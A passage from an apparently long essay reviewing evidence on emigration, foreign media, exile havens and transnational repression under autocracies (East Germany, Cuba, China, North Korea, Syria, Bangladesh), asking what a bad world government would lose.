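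Exit and voice had undermined each other for four decades, but in 1989, Hirschman wrote, they "worked hand in glove". In his revised account, the exodus showed people who had never thought of leaving that the state was losing control. It also upset those who were attached to the country, and some of them began to demand reforms that would make others want to stay. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, adds that the exodus gave protesters a focal point, an event that everyone knew about and could rally around without an organisation to lead them, which was especially useful where the secret police had broken up most organisations.

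The exodus helped protest only up to a point. In earlier work with Hyojoung Kim, Pfaff found that among places few people had left, those with more emigration had more protest, but among places many had left, those with more emigration had less. Losing a few families gives a town something to be angry about, but losing half its young workers may leave nobody to organise a march.

This pattern helps to explain how emigration could weaken the opposition in one town and inspire it across the country. Comparing counties can show that a group in Dresden that lost its organisers was weaker than a group elsewhere that kept them. But news of the crowds in Hungary and Prague reached every county, so if it made the whole population braver, the comparison would not show that effect.

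In Gehlbach's model, easier exit makes people less likely to organise, so the model can't explain the sudden protests of 1989 by the open border alone. He suggests that the risk of protesting fell more than the difficulty of leaving. The Soviet Union had already allowed Poland and Hungary to reform, and East Germans could guess that its tanks would not save their government this time. Since the border opened and the Soviet threat faded within the same few months, no one can measure their effects separately. In 2026 the sociologists Köhler and Krawietz compared six versions of the exit and voice theory with East German data from 1970 to 1989. They derived 112 testable predictions, and none of the six versions could fully explain what happened.

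Pfaff suggests more broadly that where a government is highly centralised and watches its people closely, protest needs a trigger from outside the political system, such as a sudden chance to leave. If he is right, people under a bad world government might never start to protest, however unhappy they were. He compares East Germany with Czechoslovakia, China, Poland and Hungary, but a few countries in one year can't establish a general rule. Some protests have also had triggers inside the country. China's protests of 1989 began after the death of Hu Yaobang, a reformist leader, and East Germany's revolt of 1953 began over work quotas. Pfaff could reply that neither government was as watchful as the kind he has in mind, since China had loosened its controls by 1989, and the Stasi in 1953 was three years old and much smaller than it later became.

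### Who leaves and where they go

East Germany was unusual because its people could become citizens of a rich neighbour as soon as they arrived there. But other autocracies also choose whom to let out. According to Michel and colleagues, about two-thirds of them have recently used exit visas, travel bans, passport controls or similar restrictions. In the 1970s the Soviet Union let many Jewish activists leave to avoid arresting them in large numbers. In the 1940s Mexico gave more of its permits to work in the United States to areas with unrest and strong opposition parties.

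The nineteenth-century German states may show what happens when a country loses its democrats. More than a million Germans went to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848, some of them because they had taken part. *Exit and Voice: Germany, 1848-1933*, an undated research summary, links this emigration to the Nazi vote some eighty years later. It reports that the Nazi share of the vote was 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much places differ) higher where emigration between 1848 and 1854 had been one standard deviation higher. If the standard deviation of the Nazi vote was ten percentage points, for example, that would be one to three points. Earlier and later waves of emigration, when people left mainly for economic reasons, had no such effect.

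The proposed explanation is that liberal newspapers and clubs closed when the people who ran them left, so later generations grew up without them. This is plausible, but other changes over the next eighty years could also have affected the vote in 1932, and the places that rebelled in 1848 may already have differed from others in ways that influenced it.

Emigration from Sweden seems to have had the opposite effect. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2019) studied the departure of roughly a million Swedes for the United States, most of them poor people looking for land or work. Places with unhappy workers might have had both more emigration and more protest, so they needed a cause of emigration unrelated to politics. They used severe frosts in the 1860s, which ruined harvests and pushed people to leave, especially where it was easy to reach a port. Once some villagers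 had settled in America, others found it easier to follow, so these frosts could raise emigration for decades.

Places in Sweden with more emigration for this reason later had more labour movement members, more strikers and higher turnout at elections. They also spent more on welfare and were more likely to adopt more inclusive local government. This is probably because workers who could leave for Minnesota had more bargaining power with employers and landowners at home, as in the model of Clark and colleagues. But Swedish workers could form unions and publish newspapers without going to prison. The same chance to leave might have helped them much less under a government like East Germany's.

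Emigration can weaken protest even among people who never leave. Sellars (2019), in *Emigration and Collective Action*, argues that when leaving is possible, people expect fewer others to join a protest. Someone who would never emigrate may skip a march because she thinks her neighbours will soon leave the country. But emigration can strengthen protest when workers already have organisations that survive the loss of some members, as in Sweden.

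Where emigrants go can matter as much as why they leave. After Russia's financial crisis of 1998, hundreds of thousands of people left Moldova, a former Soviet republic, to find work. Some went to Western Europe and others to Russia, depending partly on where people from their area had gone before. In *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (2017), Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues compared how the emigrants' home communities voted. Where more people had gone to the West, support for the ruling Communists fell, which contributed to the party's loss of power in 2009. Emigration to Russia did not have this effect. The economists think emigrants changed minds at home by passing on what they had seen, because the destination should have mattered much less if emigration had only removed voters or brought in money.

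In *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, Miller and Peters (2020) found a similar pattern across autocracies over half a century. Because repression and instability themselves drive people abroad, the two researchers used each country's geography and economy to predict how many people would emigrate and where they would go. Autocracies were more likely to become democratic when a large share of their emigrants was expected to go to democracies. But regimes tended to last longer when more economic emigrants were expected. Rulers seem to understand this, since they allowed less freedom to leave when most emigrants would have gone to democracies.

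Emigrants can influence politics at home only if they stay in touch. The Germans who left in the 1850s could send letters, but they could not run a newspaper in Baden from Wisconsin. Moldovans in Italy could phone home every week. East Germans received about 25 million parcels a year from the West, many from relatives. One study found that a scheme making it easier for West Germans to visit certain East German districts increased visits there by 13.5 per cent and led to more days of protest in 1989.

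These effects can oppose each other over time. A government gets relief as soon as its opponents leave, while their contacts with home and the ideas they send back take years to have an effect. In East Germany the balance changed within about three years, and a study that stopped in 1985 would have found that emigration had worked very well as a safety valve. In Sweden and Moldova, emigration took a decade or more to change politics.

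### Cuba's repeated releases

Cuba has used emigration as a safety valve for longer than any of these countries. In 1965 Fidel Castro's government opened a port to boats from Florida so that discontented Cubans could leave, and flights continued into the 1970s. In 1980 about 10,000 people crowded into the grounds of the Peruvian embassy in Havana. Castro then opened the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 Cubans left within months. Michel and colleagues note that the government chose many of them, including several thousand current and former political prisoners, along with some criminals and chronically ill people. It also organised mobs to beat people who applied to leave and throw eggs at them. One man remembered his teacher telling the class to vandalise applicants' homes after school.

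In August 1994, after a riot in Havana, Castro began letting people leave by raft, and about 35,000 set off. In July 2021 Cuba had its largest protests in decades, and the police arrested hundreds. That November Nicaragua, whose government was friendly to Cuba's, stopped requiring visas from Cubans, which opened a land route to the United States. Cuba's statistics office later reported that more than a million people had left in 2022 and 2023. The official population fell from 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to about 9.75 million at the end of 2024, and some independent demographers think the true number is below nine million.

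Each release came during or soon after a crisis, and for decades the government survived every crisis. That fits the safety-valve theory, but it also fits the possibility that the police kept the government in power and would have done so without any emigration. Protests over blackouts and food shortages also took place in 2022 and 2024, when a large part of the younger population had already left. Most Cuban emigrants went to a democracy, and many sent money and news home, so the average pattern Miller and Peters found would suggest some movement towards democracy. But the Communist Party remained the only legal party throughout these waves.

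Cuba's releases also came to do more harm to the country. A government can send away a few thousand dissidents without much harm to its economy, but when a tenth of the population leaves, it loses nurses, engineers and young parents too. East Germany had the same problem before 1961, while people could still leave without permission. Emigration works best as a safety valve when the government closely controls who leaves and another country is willing to take them.

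### From less exit to none

These studies compare people, places or countries with more emigration to those with less. They can show that Swedish villages with more emigrants had more strikes, or that East German counties with more departures had more attempted escapes a few years later. But everyone studied lived in a world with other countries. East German counties that lost almost nobody in 1984 still had West Germany next door, and people there knew that others had reached it. When Lueders subtracts the change in counties with low emigration from the change in the rest, any effect that West Germany had on both groups alike cancels out.

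The missing effect could be large. East Germany's government shaped much of its policy around the risk that people would leave, and it guaranteed employment and spent heavily on welfare partly to keep them content. If West Germany had vanished in 1970, the government could have taken down the Wall and released the people it had jailed for trying to leave, but it could also have let living standards fall without worrying that doctors would leave for the West. We cannot learn which of these changes would have mattered more by comparing Dresden with Schwerin.

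Evidence from North Korea doesn't settle how people would respond to a singleton either. The country lets almost nobody out, but its rulers still have to guard the frontier with China, punish the families of people who cross it and explain why South Korea is richer. Exit from North Korea is rare, whereas under a singleton there would be nowhere to go. People might then give up hope of a better life, or they might work as hard to change their government as East Germans did to get visas. Researchers couldn't find out which had happened by counting visa applications or border crossings, because there would be none.

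## Experiments and surveys on foreign media and comparison with other countries

People who can't leave a badly run country may still learn that others live better. Bostrom listed the example of more flourishing societies among the protections that a bad singleton would remove, and Western governments have spent heavily on the same idea. In 2008, the United States paid almost $700 million for broadcasts to foreign audiences. But it is hard to tell whether such comparisons weaken a bad government, because people choose what they watch and hear, and a Soviet citizen who tuned in to Radio Liberty, an American station, had probably already lost faith in the government.

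### West German television and the Dresden district

By the 1980s between 85 and 90 per cent of East Germans regularly watched West German television, which was in their own language and often covered East German politics. But hills and distance from the transmitters cut off most of the Dresden district, which other East Germans called the "valley of the clueless". People rarely moved house in East Germany, so hardly anyone could have settled in or left the district because of its television reception. This makes it a natural experiment, since geography determined who could watch West German television in a way that was roughly random.

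Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used a secret East German survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. Respondents put their unmarked questionnaires in a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the seven other districts.

Viewers and non-viewers supported the government about equally, but that comparison is misleading if discontented people watched more. The two political scientists compared districts instead. They estimated that about 62 per cent of respondents would watch if they lived outside the Dresden district but not if they lived in it. If average support were 0.10 points higher outside Dresden, on a scale from 1 to 4, and television caused the whole difference, that difference would have come from the 62 per cent. Watching would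 then have raised their support by 0.10 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.16 points.

Young people who could watch West German television felt more attached to East Germany, were more convinced of Marxism-Leninism and were more likely to agree with how the government used its power. With controls for age, sex and parents' occupations, the estimated effect was 0.19 to 0.26 points, depending on the question, which amounted on average to 11 to 15 per cent more support.

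The most likely reason is that they watched for fun. Access to Western television raised people's satisfaction with their free time by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made the West less appealing to some of them by showing them crime and unemployment, but the evidence for this was weaker.

The method assumes that Dresden's young people differed from others only in what they could watch. The district looked ordinary in its housing, health care, pollution and mix of industries, and it had voted much like the others in 1946, but it is only one district. Kern and Hainmueller got the same result when they replaced it with Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception, although they had only 167 respondents there.

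Applications to emigrate support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average of the eight districts. Within Dresden district, counties without Western television had about twice as many as counties with at least some reception. But East Berlin, where reception was excellent, had the second-highest rate of the eight. Lueders found that emigration tends to lead to more emigration, so earlier departures may explain some of Dresden's higher rate.

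East Germany's leaders slowly came to accept Western television. After the Berlin Wall went up, party youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west. By 1988 local officials were defending illegal satellite dishes. Officials in the town of Weissenberg reported that people had become "much more content" since a dish was installed, and that everyone who had applied to emigrate had withdrawn their application. These officials wanted to keep the dish, so they may have exaggerated. In August 1988 the Politburo legalised almost all private dishes.

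The government fell fifteen months later. In the survey, 65 per cent of respondents had agreed that it used its power in ways consistent with their views. Some may have lied despite the sealed urn, but others probably meant it and still did nothing to save the government when the crowds came out. So even if television made East Germans more content, it did little to keep the government in power.

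### Broadcasts and protest

*A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television* (Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, 2015) found that East German counties with Western television were no more likely to have protests than similar counties without it. The study tested whether Western television, even if it calmed people in ordinary times, might have encouraged protest in a crisis by showing viewers in other towns that people in Leipzig were marching and that nobody had shot them. It modelled signal strength in each county and examined 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990, mostly from police and Stasi records. The result held both before and after the Wall fell, as the researchers explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015).

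The city of Dresden saw some of the first violent clashes that October, when trains carrying refugees from Prague to the West passed through its station. People there evidently heard the news, which could also travel by radio, by telephone and through relatives. The study therefore shows that protest didn't depend on a nearby Western television signal, but it can't show what would have happened if no East German had had any Western news.

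Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff found a similar result for radio in the revolt of 1953. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, they found no sign that protest spread further where the signal from an American station in West Berlin was stronger. They think social ties mattered more. People on both sides of the Iron Curtain had credited the station with spreading the revolt, and historians had mostly agreed.

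Meeting Westerners seems to have had the opposite effect to watching them on television. Stegmann (2018) compared places on either side of the boundaries between easier and harder travel for West German visitors. The districts that were easier to visit protested more in 1989 and gave the regime less support at the polls. East Germans could watch a television series to escape daily life, but a visiting West German relative with a better car could tell them what he earned and answer their questions.

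### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

China blocks many foreign websites, but software for getting around the blocks is cheap and easy to find. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave such software to students in Beijing to see what they would do with it. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities, set aside 331 who already used similar tools, and randomly chose two-thirds of the rest to receive free access to the open internet for 18 months.

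For the first four months, some of the students were also encouraged to read foreign news. They received newsletters for two months that described blocked news sites and explained how their coverage differed from China's, then four short quizzes over the next two months. Each quiz paid $2.50 for a right answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

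Free access alone led almost no students to read foreign news often. Out of every 100 students who received only the software, about 55 switched it on, 40 used it regularly, and at most two of those often read foreign news. A habit of ignoring free offers doesn't explain this, since 86 per cent of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Fear doesn't explain it well either, because most of the students used the software to look at pornography at least once, although they knew that it logged their activity.

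The newsletters made little difference, but students who had both the software and the quizzes began to spend several minutes a week on the *New York Times* site and kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free access ran out, 23 per cent of them paid to renew it. Chen and Yang conclude that most students had never looked for foreign news because they underestimated what it could tell them. Yang told the American Economic Association that those who want to help need to "tell people where to look."

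Reading foreign news changed students' views. They trusted the central government less than students who had not been reading it, by 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and were more likely to want fundamental changes to China's political system. They expected the economy to grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, while the others expected 6.8. Official growth was 6.9 per cent, so unless that figure was too high, foreign news made their forecasts less accurate. It also made the students too optimistic about the United States.

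The share of students planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from about 21 per cent, but the students did not become more likely to protest. In Hirschman's terms, the news led to exit more than voice. Under a single world government, students who came to distrust it would have no foreign graduate schools to apply to.

Information also spread slowly between students. A student whose roommate read about a censored event was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Using these figures in a simple model, Chen and Yang found that censorship could survive even if far more students had free access, but that the whole student population would end up informed if every student also received the same encouragement. A government facing that prospect would presumably tighten its controls, but this experiment was too small for China's government to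 need to. The students also came from elite universities, and about a quarter of them had left the study by the last survey.

### When accurate information helps the government

For decades, many Chinese people thought too highly of other countries, although the usual argument is that people in closed countries think too highly of their own. A television host told his audience that a mobile phone plan in Los Angeles was only $9.90 a year. A fake "Indian Immigration Bureau" on Chinese social media described free treatment in luxurious hospitals.

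In a 2012 experiment, the political scientist Haifeng Huang asked Chinese internet users about incomes, life expectancy and safety in rich countries, then told a random half the right answers. Huang (2021), in *From “the Moon Is Rounder Abroad” to “Bravo, My Country”*, reports that people who had overestimated conditions abroad were more critical of China than the rest. Correcting their overestimates raised their opinion of China and its political system by about nine percentage points.

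Those who had underestimated life abroad matter more for the theory of outside benchmarks. According to the theory, learning that foreigners were better off than they had thought should have made them think less of their own government, but their opinion of China barely changed. They may have expected to catch up, since China was growing quickly at the time. People in a stagnant country might be less patient.

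Huang and Yao-Yuan Yeh later let people choose which foreign articles they wanted to read, then gave the articles to only some of those who had chosen them. Reading the articles often improved people's view of China, even though critics of the government were keener to read them. The choice of articles may explain why this seems to contradict the Beijing experiment. Huang and Yeh's result comes mainly from realistic reports about life in other countries, while the Beijing quizzes sent students to stories about polluted groundwater, inequality and labour unrest in China.

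So foreign media can threaten a government in two ways, by showing that other countries do better and by revealing what the government hides at home. The Chinese evidence is stronger for the second. In principle, a free press inside a singleton could expose what the government hides, even with no foreign country to compare it with. But a bad singleton would probably not allow a free press, and journalists would have nowhere else to publish from.

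### North and South Korea

North Korea is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a better-run neighbour brings down a bad government. The Kim family has ruled since the 1940s. South Koreans share the North's language and much of its history, and the Bank of Korea estimates that their income per head is nearly thirty times higher. Almost 11 million North Koreans, more than 40 per cent of the population, are undernourished, according to Civicus Monitor's *North Korea* (2026).

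Censorship alone can't explain this, because smugglers have brought in South Korean dramas on discs and memory sticks for decades. More than 80 per cent of refugees who left between 2016 and 2020 had watched foreign videos, according to a survey that South Korea's unification ministry published in 2024. The share in the whole population is probably lower, because people who flee are likely to have watched more than people who stay. But the dramas have reached even the army. In October 2026 Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster, released a training film, made in about 2023, that was meant to stop soldiers watching foreign videos. Seoul Shinmun (2026), a South Korean newspaper, noted that the film contained many scenes from South Korean and American dramas.

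The film also shows guards handcuffing soldiers and civilians in front of a crowd for watching South Korean programmes. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026) reports that the film calls watching them treason and threatens at least five years of forced labour without amnesty, and that its narrator demands immediate execution. Because it is a training film, it is better evidence of what the army wants soldiers to fear than of how many people the army punishes. Civicus Monitor reports that students have been executed for watching foreign videos. Such reports are hard to check, and punishments vary a good deal from case to case, as 38 North's *Why do punishments differ when North Koreans are caught with foreign content?* discusses.

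In July 2026 the police in Pyongsong arrested two young people for watching a South Korean drama. According to Seoul Shinmun, a friend watching with them had informed on them and helped the police catch them in the act, and their families feared banishment to a remote area. When any friend may be an informer, people can be afraid to tell one another that the South is richer, even if they all know it. In Schoppa's account, protest depends on each person guessing that the neighbours are just as angry, and this kind of policing makes that much harder.

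The severity of the punishments suggests that North Korea's rulers think the comparison is dangerous, but they could be mistaken. East Germany's leaders thought the same about Western television in the 1960s and changed their minds. The North Korean government doesn't object to everything foreign. *North Korean state TV turns to Disney's 'Frozen II' for English lessons* (Chung, 2026) reports that state television broadcast about seven minutes of the film in September 2026. The film is set in a fantasy kingdom, so it can teach English without showing how ordinary families in Seoul live.

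### Rulers who choose the comparison

A government can also publicise countries that are doing worse. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese state media reported at length on other countries' failures and suppressed discussion of China's own mistakes. A common joke was that foreigners couldn't even "copy homework" from China. Private publishers ran similar stories because they attracted readers, and some reused one story of chaos abroad, changing only the country's name and a few details. Huang (2015) found in *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society* that people who knew about political instability abroad could be more satisfied with China.

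This kind of flattery can backfire when people learn the truth. In March 2020 Huang asked more than 2,000 Chinese people how popular China was abroad. In surveys the year before, a median of 35 per cent of people in North American and Western European countries had viewed it favourably, but 83 per cent of his respondents overestimated its popularity. When he told a random group the true results, their opinion of China and its government fell by 5.6 percentage points. He measured the effect immediately afterwards, so it may not have lasted once they went back to their usual news.

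A world government could not point to disasters in other countries to make itself look better. It could still point to its worst-run province or to the wars that came before it, and it would control the schools and archives from which most people learned about those wars. Some surveys that reflect badly on governments would also be impossible, because they depend on asking foreigners.

### Who can act on a comparison

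These experiments tested students, internet users and teenagers, who had no power to change policy. Nobody has run a similar experiment on serving officials, although the Soviet leaders' loss of faith suggests that officials may matter most. In the Beijing study, students who already used software to evade censorship came from richer and better-connected households than the others and were more sceptical of the government. The people closest to power may therefore be among the best informed about the government's failures. They also have the most to lose from a change, and China's government has survived their scepticism so far.

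The government could cut off these people too, but doing so would harm its own interests. Chen and Yang note that China tolerates much of the software that evades its censorship, probably because many companies need it to reach the global internet. A government without foreign customers or competitors would have less reason to tolerate this software.

Even a well-informed subject or official has to believe that the other country is a fair comparison. A North Korean who sees a full refrigerator in a South Korean drama may think it is a prop. Even if he believes it is real, he may think that the South is rich because of American money and that his own country could never live like that. In late 2023 Kim Jong Un gave up the official goal of reunification and began to describe South Korea as a separate, hostile state. He had military reasons, but the change may also have weakened the comparison,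 because a foreign enemy's wealth is less embarrassing than that of the other half of one's own nation.

People who believe that another country is better off still need some way to act on that belief. East Germans had known for decades that West Germans were richer, but they brought down their government only when the border began to open and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Gorbachev could act on what he knew about the West because he ran the Soviet Union. Most North Koreans can neither bring down their government nor change it from the top, so knowing about the South may make them unhappier without making their rulers less secure.

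## Exiles, foreign havens and rulers who flee

Foreign havens shelter both fallen rulers and their opponents. Under a singleton, neither would have anywhere to flee. This would probably weaken the opponents, but it might also make rulers fight harder to keep power.

### What opponents can do from abroad

A haven keeps opponents alive and out of prison. It may also let them publish, raise money, lobby foreign governments and set up a government in waiting. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini spent thirteen years in Iraq preaching against the shah of Iran, and his followers smuggled cassettes of his sermons into Iran. When Iraq expelled him in October 1978, he moved to a village near Paris and gave more than a hundred interviews in four months. He flew home on 1 February 1979, and the shah's last government fell ten days later. A haven can also help someone who will rule badly, and the government Khomeini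 founded went on to execute thousands of its opponents.

The Sandinista rebels in Nicaragua used Costa Rica as a base for attacks on Anastasio Somoza's government. In June 1979 they and their allies also named a junta there to replace him. Somoza fled in July, and the junta reached Managua within days.

It is often hard to tell how much the exiles themselves achieved. Archbishop Makarios, the elected president of Cyprus, fled to Britain after a coup in July 1974, appealed to the UN Security Council, and returned as president five months later. Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, credit him with bringing down the regime that had ousted him. But Turkey invaded Cyprus five days after the coup, and the coup's leader resigned three days after that, so the invasion probably did more than Makarios's appeal to bring down the regime.

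The political scientists Isabelle DeSisto and Elizabeth Nugent studied every revolutionary episode from 1900 to 2014. *Is exile a dead end* (Good Authority, 2026) reports that 31 per cent involved at least one challenger who had been in exile. These revolutions lasted longer and killed more people, especially when the exiles had stayed close to home, led the movement themselves or won support from a foreign government, but they were not necessarily more likely to succeed. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for the revolution's aims and whether it was urban or rural. Still, a brutal government drives more people abroad and fights harder to survive, so the exiles may not have caused much of the extra violence.

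Exiles tend to lose influence over time. Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories of Exile Movements* (2025) follows 41 exiled groups and finds that those abroad for more than a few years generally returned because of others' actions, such as a new resistance movement at home or an invading army. Armed groups faded fastest because their supporters expected regular attacks, while a government in exile could keep going by meeting every few months. The Rada of the Belarusian Democratic Republic, in exile for 107 years, outlived the Soviet Union but played little part in its fall.

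Leaving can also damage an opponent's standing with people who stayed. Alexei Navalny, the best-known critic of Vladimir Putin, recovered in Germany from a poisoning and flew back to Russia in 2021, although he expected to be arrested. DeSisto and Nugent think his return cemented his credibility. He died in prison in 2024. DeSisto and Nugent describe the Russian opposition abroad as divided and struggling to stay relevant.

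### Banishment instead of killing

Governments often send their opponents abroad, as East Germany did. Sznajder and Roniger (2009), in the *Introduction* to their history of political exile in Latin America, argue that exile regulated politics in countries that had failed to include everyone in it. Winners could remove losers without killing them. Sznajder and Roniger explain in a later chapter that exile was already part of Latin American states' political culture by the time those states had stable institutions. Laurence Whitehead, who endorsed the book, called exile "an alternative to the gulag and to uncontrollable civil conflict".

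Argentina shows how foreign havens could shelter both a ruler's critics and the ruler himself. In 1845 Domingo Sarmiento, in exile in Chile, published a famous attack on the dictator Juan Manuel de Rosas. Rosas lost a decisive battle in 1852, fled to England and farmed near Southampton until he died. Sarmiento became president in 1868. Under the constitution of 1853, anyone the president sought to detain without trial during a state of siege could choose to leave the country instead.

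The generals who seized power in Argentina in March 1976 suspended that right. By then, South America's military governments were hunting one another's exiles in a joint campaign called Operation Condor. Juan José Torres, a former president of Bolivia, had taken refuge in Buenos Aires, and kidnappers murdered him there that June. Over the next few years, the Argentine government killed thousands of its own citizens, most of them in secret.

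This sequence fits the idea that repression becomes deadlier when exile is no longer possible. But the generals had decided to destroy the left before they restricted its escape, so the restrictions were part of their plan, not the reason for it. Many people also escaped to Mexico, Spain or Sweden, and some of them helped publicize the killings.

Exile did not make Latin America peaceful either. The defeated side in a nineteenth-century civil war could regroup in a neighbouring country and return to fight another. Banishment may have saved the lives of prominent losers while prolonging the wars in which their followers died. That would fit DeSisto and Nugent's finding that revolutions with exiles are longer and bloodier.

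However, a government can sometimes banish people to territory it already controls. In 1815 Britain sent Napoleon to the remote island of St Helena, where he stayed until he died. A world government could isolate its opponents in the same way, so losing foreign havens would not force it to kill them. But its rulers would have less reason for mercy than a Latin American president who knew he might need asylum himself after the next coup.

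### The exit a ruler needs

A ruler who is losing a civil war might give up power if his enemies promised to spare his life, but they could break that promise once he had disarmed. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric argues that exile solves this problem by putting the ruler beyond their reach. Idi Amin, whose government had killed several hundred thousand Ugandans, fled in 1979 as his enemies approached the capital, and he lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia for the rest of his life.

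Suppose staying in power is worth 1 to a ruler, comfortable exile 0.4, and prison or death 0. If he has a 20 per cent chance of winning, fighting on is worth 0.2, so he leaves. But if he sees a 60 per cent chance that his hosts will eventually hand him over, exile is worth only 0.16, so he fights. If he has nowhere to go and expects no mercy, he should fight on however poor his chances are.

Charles Taylor gave up power in Liberia in 2003 in return for asylum in Nigeria, whose president said publicly that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. But the American president, George W. Bush, refused to meet Nigeria's president until Nigeria gave Taylor up. Nigeria did so in 2006, and a court later sentenced Taylor to fifty years in prison.

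Most fallen dictators who went abroad have been luckier. In *Where do ousted dictators go?* (Good Authority, 2017), Krcmaric and his colleague Abel Escribà-Folch recorded where every exiled dictator had gone since 1946 and found 52 host countries. The United States, Britain, Russia, Argentina and France had each taken at least five. Dictators from developing countries very often went to their country's former colonial ruler. They tended to avoid democracies, except powerful ones that had been their allies. When Yahya Jammeh of Gambia lost an election and faced a threat of invasion in 2017, he left for Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that had not joined the International Criminal Court.

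Exile has become less common. By 2012 fewer than 10 per cent of ousted dictators went abroad. The end of the Cold War gave the superpowers less reason to shelter old clients, but Krcmaric thinks the threat of prosecution matters more. In October 1998 the British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, at Spain's request. This was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes, and it gave other rulers reason to doubt that retirement abroad was still safe.

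To test this, Krcmaric compared rulers before and after 1998. An early draft, *The Price of Justice* (2014), counts a ruler as culpable once state agents under him have deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group in a sustained campaign. From 1960 to 1997, culpable rulers were about as likely as others to go into exile. The published study, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), found that they had since become about six times less likely to do so. Other rulers still went abroad at the same rate as before, so a general shortage of hosts can't easily explain the change.

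The draft put the difference at about seven times, but its margin of error runs from about one and a half times to more than forty. The superpowers may also have protected an unusually large number of brutal clients, in which case the end of the Cold War would have hurt culpable rulers most.

Kubota and colleagues found no sign that leaders who went into exile after the late 1990s had better or worse human rights records than those who did so earlier. The average record should have improved if brutal rulers had largely stopped fleeing, so this finding counts somewhat against Krcmaric's argument. But the data cover only the 91 leaders who went into exile, and the study uses a general scale of state abuse, which may not single out mass killers.

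Krcmaric also found that after 1998, civil wars lasted longer under culpable rulers than under others, which had not been true before. But *The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric 2015) estimates that rulers became about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities. Krcmaric attributes this to rulers wanting to keep the option of exile, which atrocities would now put at risk.

That incentive depends on a haven being available to rulers who show restraint. The head of a world government would have no foreign refuge whether he had killed a million people or none. He would therefore have the same reason to fight on as a brutal ruler with nowhere to flee, and the prospect of exile would give him no reason to hold back. His successors could still offer him safety at home, but he would have to trust them to keep their word. Knowing this, he might work from his first day in office to make sure that no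 one could ever remove him.

Sheltering fallen rulers has drawbacks, because exile is often temporary. Kubota and colleagues' data cover 91 leaders who fled between 1970 and 2014. Of these, 58 per cent eventually went home, after an average of about six and a half years. *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025), a later version of the work, found that most exiled leaders return and resume power. *I'll Be Back?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2023) argues that exiled rulers can destabilise the countries they left. A new world government would avoid one such danger, because its predecessor would have no neighbouring state in which to raise an army.

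### Assad in Moscow and Hasina in Delhi

In 2017 Escribà-Folch and Krcmaric gave Bashar al-Assad of Syria as an example of a ruler who fought on because he had no good way out. He fought for another seven years but fled to Russia when rebels advanced on Damascus in December 2024. By then the war had killed about half a million people. On 11 August 2026 a court in Damascus sentenced him to death in his absence, as Alsayed and Kassabali (2026) report in *Former Syrian President Assad sentenced to death in absentia*.

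Syria's new government has asked Russia to send Bashar al-Assad back. In October 2026 a Russian deputy foreign minister called the decision to grant him asylum final, even though relations between the two countries were improving, according to Observador's *Rússia reitera recusa em entregar à Síria presidente deposto Bashar al-Assad* (2026). Assad had a haven and used it at the last moment. We can't know how long he would have held out in Damascus without one, or whether he would have left years earlier if he had trusted more countries to protect him.

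Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, fled to India on 5 August 2024 as crowds marched on her residence. The UN human rights office later estimated that up to 1,400 people had died in the protests, most of them shot by the security forces. In November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence, and Bangladesh again asked India to extradite her. Neither India nor Russia belongs to the International Criminal Court, so both cases fit the pattern of rulers choosing hosts unlikely to give them up.

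Hasina's fall also allowed Tarique Rahman, a leader of the main opposition party, to return in December 2025 after 17 years in London. He became prime minister after an election two months later. Students in Bangladesh had led the uprising that ousted Hasina, which matches Inclusive Peace's finding that long-term exiles usually benefit from other people's struggles.

### Governments that pursue exiles

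Many governments now try to silence their critics abroad, a practice researchers call transnational repression. It offers a partial test of what happens as havens become less safe. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 126 new physical incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) attributes them to at least 54 governments, more than a quarter of those in the world. *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) attributes 319 of the incidents to China, 160 to Turkey and 100 to Russia.

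Of the 126 incidents in 2025, 97 were detentions or unlawful deportations, which usually require help from the country where the exile lives. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said this had avoided retaliation from China. In November 2024 Kenyan officers helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi, where he had gone for a book launch. Democracies rarely help foreign security services directly, but their immigration authorities sometimes deport dissidents. The United States sent a Russian dissident home in 2025, and the Russian authorities arrested him on arrival.

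Governments also misuse extradition requests and Interpol, the organisation through which police forces share information. A member state can ask Interpol to issue a Red Notice, a request for other countries to find and provisionally arrest someone. Interpol has 45 people to check more than 10,000 of these a year, or over 200 each. Leaked documents showed that it approved 90 per cent of Russia's requests even after it had tightened its checks on them.

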